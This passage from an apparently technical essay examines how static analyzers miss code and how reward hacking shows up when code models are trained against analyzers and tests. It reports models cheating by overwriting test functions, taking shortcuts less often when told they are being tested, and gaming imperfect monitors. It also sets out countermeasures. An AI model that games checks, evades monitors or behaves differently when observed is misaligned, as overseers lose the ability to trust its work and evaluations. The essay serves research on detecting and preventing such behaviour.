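Anthropic also searched the model's training for cheating, defined here as looking for answers, reference solutions or hidden tests outside the task's own materials. On a large group of coding tasks, the model earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06 percent of attempts, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 percent for earlier models. Unrewarded cheating was far more common. On tasks that the new model shared with recent ones, every model tried to cheat in roughly 20 to 28 percent of attempts, and the new model was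 at the low end. Silencing a type error with `any` or a suppression comment would not have counted as cheating.

Staged tests may also become less reliable as models improve. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice describes a task with a tempting shortcut and two versions of the instructions, one of which began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs without that line and 7 percent with it. The line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it.

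The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It concerns one task, and the shortcut had nothing to do with type checking. DeepSeek v4 Pro, by contrast, never mentioned suspecting a test in 101 runs of the chart task. But if newer models do behave better when they think they are being tested, an experiment with planted type errors will underestimate how often they take shortcuts in real projects, unless the researchers make the repository look like ordinary work.

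## How can the gaps be closed or watched?

A developer can improve the analyzer, rewrite code so that the analyzer can follow it, forbid the constructs that switch off checking, or train the model differently. Each approach covers different gaps, and the effort required varies widely.

### Analyzers that miss less

Livshits and colleagues argued against full soundness because an analyzer that assumed the worst about every `eval` would warn about nearly everything. Smaragdakis and Kastrinis (2018), in *Defensive Points-To Analysis*, found a partial way around this for Java. Their analysis does assume the worst about reflection, native code and dynamically loaded classes, but it gives a result only where such code can't interfere. Take this example:

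```
y.shape = new Circle()
plugin.run(y)
x = y.shape
x.draw()
```

Without the second line, `x` must refer to the new circle, and the last line gets a call-graph edge to the circle's `draw`. With it, an analyzer that has no code for the plug-in can't rule out that the plug-in replaced the shape. A typical soundy tool ignores that possibility and concludes that `x` is a circle. The defensive analysis leaves the set of possible objects empty, which here means "unknown" rather than "nothing". A checker built on this analysis can therefore list the calls it hasn't covered.

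*Eventually Sound Points-To Analysis with Missing Code* (Bastani, Clapp and colleagues, 2017) presents Optix, a tool for Android apps that starts from the opposite assumption, that framework code without a model does nothing. Optix then adds checks to the app, which send a report when a run contradicts that assumption.

Suppose an app puts a secret into a list, takes it out again and sometimes sends it over the internet. Without a model of the list, the analyzer concludes that nothing comes out. Optix's check records which object comes out when the app runs. If that object is the secret, the analyzer adds this fact and works out what follows from it, so it finds the leak even if the app didn't send the secret during that run.

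The researchers call the resulting guarantee eventual soundness. Any run that contradicts the analysis produces at least one report, and there can only be finitely many reports, so the analysis eventually becomes correct for all later runs. Nobody can tell when this has happened. In hour-long tests with random inputs, about a fifth of the apps produced their last report in the final 1 percent of the run, so more gaps probably remained.

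*Heaps Don't Lie* (Grech, Fourtounis and colleagues, 2017) also uses data from running programs, but takes it from memory. Its tool takes a heap snapshot, which records the objects in memory, the links between them and the chain of calls that created each one. The static analyzer then uses these facts as a starting point.

For example, a program might read the names of 1,000 plug-in classes from a file and use three of them in one run. Tamiflex, an older tool that logs reflective calls, would record only those three. A snapshot contains the whole list, so an analyzer with some support for reflection can consider all 1,000. The method also works for objects that native code or a framework created, because they end up in the same memory.

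| | What it achieved | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive analysis | Guaranteed results for 34 to 74% of variables, depending on the program | No result for the other variables |
| Optix | 39 suspicious data flows found, compared with 3 before and 125 with a full set of handwritten models | Apps ran 4.3% slower (median), or about 50% slower at worst |
| Heap snapshots | 99.5% of the calls in new runs (median), compared with 76.9% for Tamiflex | Java programs ran 39 times slower during recording (median) |

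Only the defensive analysis gives results that hold for every run, under mild assumptions about memory and parallel code. In the median program, it reached a conclusion for 45.6 percent of variables when it assumed a particular chain of callers, and for 35.5 percent otherwise. A single unknown native function, used by Java's maps, would have blocked all conclusions after any insertion into a map, so the researchers marked it as harmless by hand. If a reward treated every unknown as a fault, most programs would fail, whatever their quality.

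Optix slowed apps down considerably where a check ended up in a loop that runs constantly. For the five slowest apps, Bastani and colleagues wrote models for between 1 and 15 framework functions each, which cut the slowdown from 28–50 percent to 7–31 percent. Optix tracks only objects, so if a library function adds 1 to a secret number and returns the result, Optix doesn't connect the two numbers.

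The snapshot figure comes from recording each program on a small input and predicting its calls on a larger one. A program behaves much the same on both inputs, so the result provides little evidence about code that neither reaches. On Android, Grech and colleagues measured no clear slowdown in real apps during recording, though the static analysis afterwards typically took 60 to 80 percent longer. A leak detector then flagged 2.6 times as many suspicious data flows in Instagram. The researchers don't report how many were real, and a larger call graph can also produce more false positives.

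A developer who trains a code model already runs its programs on tests, so both methods would have executions to observe. A 39-fold slowdown is hardly practical for every program in a training run, but taking snapshots of a small sample might be. Neither method observes code that the tests don't reach, although the analyzer can apply observations from elsewhere to that code.

### Tracing missing calls and rewriting code

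These methods add missing facts without explaining why the analyzer missed them. In November 2026, Rafieian and colleagues published a study in which AI agents traced individual gaps to their causes. The system compares the call graphs of three Java analyzers, WALA, OPAL and Soot, with the calls that programs make when they run. When a call is missing from a graph, an agent reads the source code of both the program and the analyzer and proposes a cause, which consists of a pattern in the program and the place in the analyzer that fails to handle it. A typical pattern is a reflective lookup in which the class name isn't a constant. "Reflection" alone would be too vague, since analyzers handle some reflection.

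The agent may be wrong, so the system accepts a cause only if it passes three checks:

1. An agent writes a small program that reproduces the missing call.
2. An agent writes code that detects the pattern in a running program. It has to flag both the original missing call and the one in the small program.
3. An agent adds a warning to the analyzer at the suspected place. The warning has to appear when the analyzer processes the small program.

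WALA's missing model for maps, described earlier, is one of the causes found this way. The agent first attributed the missing call to reflection. When the detector for that pattern didn't account for the call, the agent traced the lost object to the map.

Of 1,459 missing calls, agents explained 151 individually, and a manual audit confirmed the cause in every case. The system assigned another 1,227 to one of these causes by running the detectors on the other programs. The researchers re-analyzed 100 of those from scratch and found the assigned cause in 86 and a different cause already on the list in the other 14. The remaining 81 missing calls failed one of the steps. Each individual analysis took half an hour on average with Claude Opus 4.8.

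The audit depends on the researchers' judgment. The study also excludes calls that the Java runtime makes by itself, which Sui and colleagues had found to be one of the two main causes of missing calls.

The warnings from the third check may be the most useful result. Rafieian and colleagues merged them into a version of each analyzer that reports where its call graph may be incomplete. They estimate that in new programs the warnings cover 74 percent of missing calls for WALA, 82 percent for Soot and 92 percent for OPAL. In a direct test on eight new programs, the warnings covered 23 of 29 causes. The study doesn't give a rate of false warnings, because a call that didn't occur in one run might occur in another.

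Such a version warns about code that uses a gap, which distinguishes it from code that the analyzer followed completely. A developer could reduce the reward for code that triggers these warnings, much as REAL's cautious detectors do, though nobody appears to have tried this with a whole-program analyzer.

The warnings also have to come from realistic programs. Causes found in a set of small test programs, each written to exercise one difficult feature, matched only 2.9 percent of the missing calls in real programs.

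Some gaps can be closed by fixing the analyzer. Soot's maintainers received five reports, confirmed four of the problems and fixed three. WALA's maintainers confirmed two and described a third problem as a deliberate trade-off that they should document more clearly. The soundiness manifesto had called for this kind of disclosure.

If the maintainers don't close a gap, a programmer can sometimes rewrite the code to avoid it. The researchers gave a coding agent the reports on 47 missing calls and told it to remove the pattern without changing what the program did. A second agent wrote tests for the affected code. A rewrite counted as successful if the program passed these tests and the call was no longer missing, and 30 of the 47 succeeded. The study describes three of them:

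| Analyzer | Original code | Rewritten code | Calls recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soot | Java's library picks the class for a web connection by name | The program creates a connection of a specific class | 31 |
| WALA | The program reads another class's field by reflection | The program gets the value through an ordinary method call | 4 |
| OPAL | A library function supplies every value of a fixed set of message types | The program lists the message types itself | 4 |

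The second rewrite is a clear improvement. The other two may have made the programs less flexible. A programmer who adds a message type now has to remember to add it to the list, and a specific connection class may not work for every address the library could have handled. Tests of current behaviour can easily miss such problems.

In the 17 failures, the program either needed a library function that the agent couldn't safely replace or did something that no static analysis could resolve. Closing those gaps requires a better model in the analyzer or information from running the program.

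### Forbidding constructs

Rafieian and colleagues point out that a sound type system also restricts programs, because it accepts only those it can analyze. A project can add its own restrictions. Strict compiler settings report missing annotations. Lint rules, which forbid particular patterns in code, can reject `any`, type assertions and suppression comments. Rust's compiler can be set to reject every `unsafe` block in a project's own code, though not in the libraries it uses. All of these checks take little compute.

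Such bans suit escape hatches because a tool can recognize an escape hatch from the code alone, without predicting what the program will do, which is where analyzers fail. A rule that uses type information can even flag the `any` that `JSON.parse` returns. Escape hatches also usually have a checked alternative, such as `unknown` instead of `any`.

Unmodelled features are much harder to ban. Many programs depend on them. Smaragdakis and Kastrinis note that banning reflection alone would rule out about 80 percent of the Java programs in a collection of 461. Often the feature is outside the project's own code. An Android callback starts in the framework, and Grech and colleagues counted more than 6,000 native methods in one version of Java. Other features have no keyword to search for. A JavaScript program that computes a property name looks much the same whether the property holds a number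 or a function.

A ban on a whole feature also excludes uses that analyzers can follow, such as reflection with a constant class name. A ban works best for a construct that is easy to recognize and rarely necessary, such as Python's `eval`, which Bandit already reports.

False positives do more harm when the rules are stricter. A programmer normally suppresses the warning when a checker rejects correct code. If the project forbids that, the programmer has to rewrite working code or find another way to silence the warning. Similarly, when a model in training writes correct code that triggers a false alarm, it loses reward, so training favors variants that avoid the alarm, including ones the analyzer can't analyze.

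A complete ban on suppressions would have forced Pohle's agents to leave hundreds of type errors in place or change what the programs did. It is safer to allow a suppression only if it has a written reason and someone other than its author reviews it. The rule must also be stored where the agent can't edit it.

Fewer false positives would reduce the pressure at its source, which is a reason to fix noisy rules before making them mandatory, even if the analyzer then misses a few more faults.

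### Changing the training

An analyzer used in a reward needs to be paired with tests, as in REAL's hybrid reward. A developer can also reject certain shortcuts outright, as the integrity audit did for proofs.

*Steering RL Training* (2025) compared three countermeasures in an experiment that used no static analyzer. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved programming problems and earned a reward for passing tests, but a loophole let it overwrite the function that ran the tests. Before training, it used or tried to use the loophole in 0.09 percent of its answers. After training without any countermeasure, it cheated in 79 percent.

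Two of the countermeasures need a monitor that flags cheating in answers. A penalty subtracts points from flagged answers, and screening removes them from training. With a monitor that was always right, the penalty reduced cheating to about zero and screening reduced it to 0.9 percent. The models trained with either method also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole.

*Steering RL Training* suggests that a little cheating remained after screening because some answers that overwrote the test function stayed in the training and reinforced the habit. The monitor didn't count these answers as cheating because they also solved the problem.

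No real developer has a perfect monitor, so the researchers also simulated one that was right 90 percent of the time. With this monitor and the penalty, cheating averaged 15 percent over three runs, because one of the runs learned to cheat. A cheating answer earned 3.5 points if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor caught it. An honest wrong answer also earned 0.5. The average reward for cheating was therefore:

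```
0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8
```

Cheating still scored higher on average than an honest failure. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 points would have lowered the average for cheating to −0.1, but it would also have taken more points from honest answers that the monitor flagged by mistake.

This calculation assumes that the monitor's errors are random, but an analyzer's errors usually aren't. No penalty, however large, applies to a fault in one of the analyzer's gaps. A larger penalty does penalize false alarms more heavily, which strengthens the incentive to produce code that falls in the gaps.

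The third countermeasure, inoculation prompting, needs no monitor. During training, the developer adds an instruction that encourages the model to exploit the loophole. The developer then removes the instruction after training, hoping the model has learned to cheat only when asked. In this experiment, the protection was modest and varied a lot between runs, and the instruction that protected best also reduced coding ability the most.

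*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar ranking. All the methods it tested kept cheating below 20 percent, but two preserved the model's real performance better than inoculation prompting did: penalties, and removing cheating examples from the data used before reinforcement learning. Removing the examples also kept cheating near zero throughout.

*Steering RL Training* used only three runs per set-up, and results varied widely between runs. The conference version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, added medical conversations and concluded that the best methods did about as well as training without a loophole. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used ten runs per set-up in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* and concluded, less optimistically, that no method fully removed cheating without some loss of performance.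 A model can also learn to game an imperfect monitor.

Their results support the distinction between random and systematic errors. Simulated monitors with random errors, at 70 and 90 percent accuracy, worked as well as or better than realistic monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. A developer choosing an analyzer to use in a reward should therefore look at how many faults it misses, which ones, and whether they have something in common.

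Easier problems made cheating less common even without a monitor. The model learned to cheat in every unmonitored run on the hardest set, compared with 60 percent of those on the easiest. This fits the earlier argument that faulty code takes over when a model rarely finds a correct solution.

Penalties would probably work best against escape hatches, because a lint rule can find nearly every `any` or suppression comment. The rule can't distinguish justified uses from unjustified ones, so a penalty would discourage justified uses too. Developers have no comparable monitor for features the analyzer doesn't model.

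Developers who use one analyzer in the reward can keep a second one out of it and use that one only to score the finished model. If the first analyzer's findings fall sharply during training and the second one's don't, the model has probably learned to avoid the first tool's warnings without writing better code. This works only if the two tools have different gaps. Tools that share a framework often share its gaps, as some of the Android analyzers apparently did.

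Even using analyzers with separate origins may not be enough. Wong and colleagues found that training against a language model used as a monitor lowered its accuracy by 43 percent. The accuracy of three other language models not used in the training fell by between 30 and 34 percent on the same answers. Static analyzers may behave differently, but a different kind of check, such as running attack scripts against the finished program, would be safer for the final score.

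The easiest measure is to count unchecked constructs before and after training. The developer gives both versions of the model the same tasks and counts `any`, suppression comments, `eval` and reflective calls per thousand lines of code. Counting per line, which Lee and colleagues didn't do, keeps longer programs from distorting the result.

Constructs without a keyword need a different count. While the tests run, the developer can record which functions call which and compare these calls with the analyzer's call graph. If the share of recorded calls missing from the graph rises during training, the analyzer is covering less of the model's code. This could have an innocent cause, such as a shift towards larger programs, so someone would still have to check whether faults are more common in the code the analyzer misses. The developer should also keep the counts out of the reward, or the model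 may learn to replace the listed constructs with unlisted ones.
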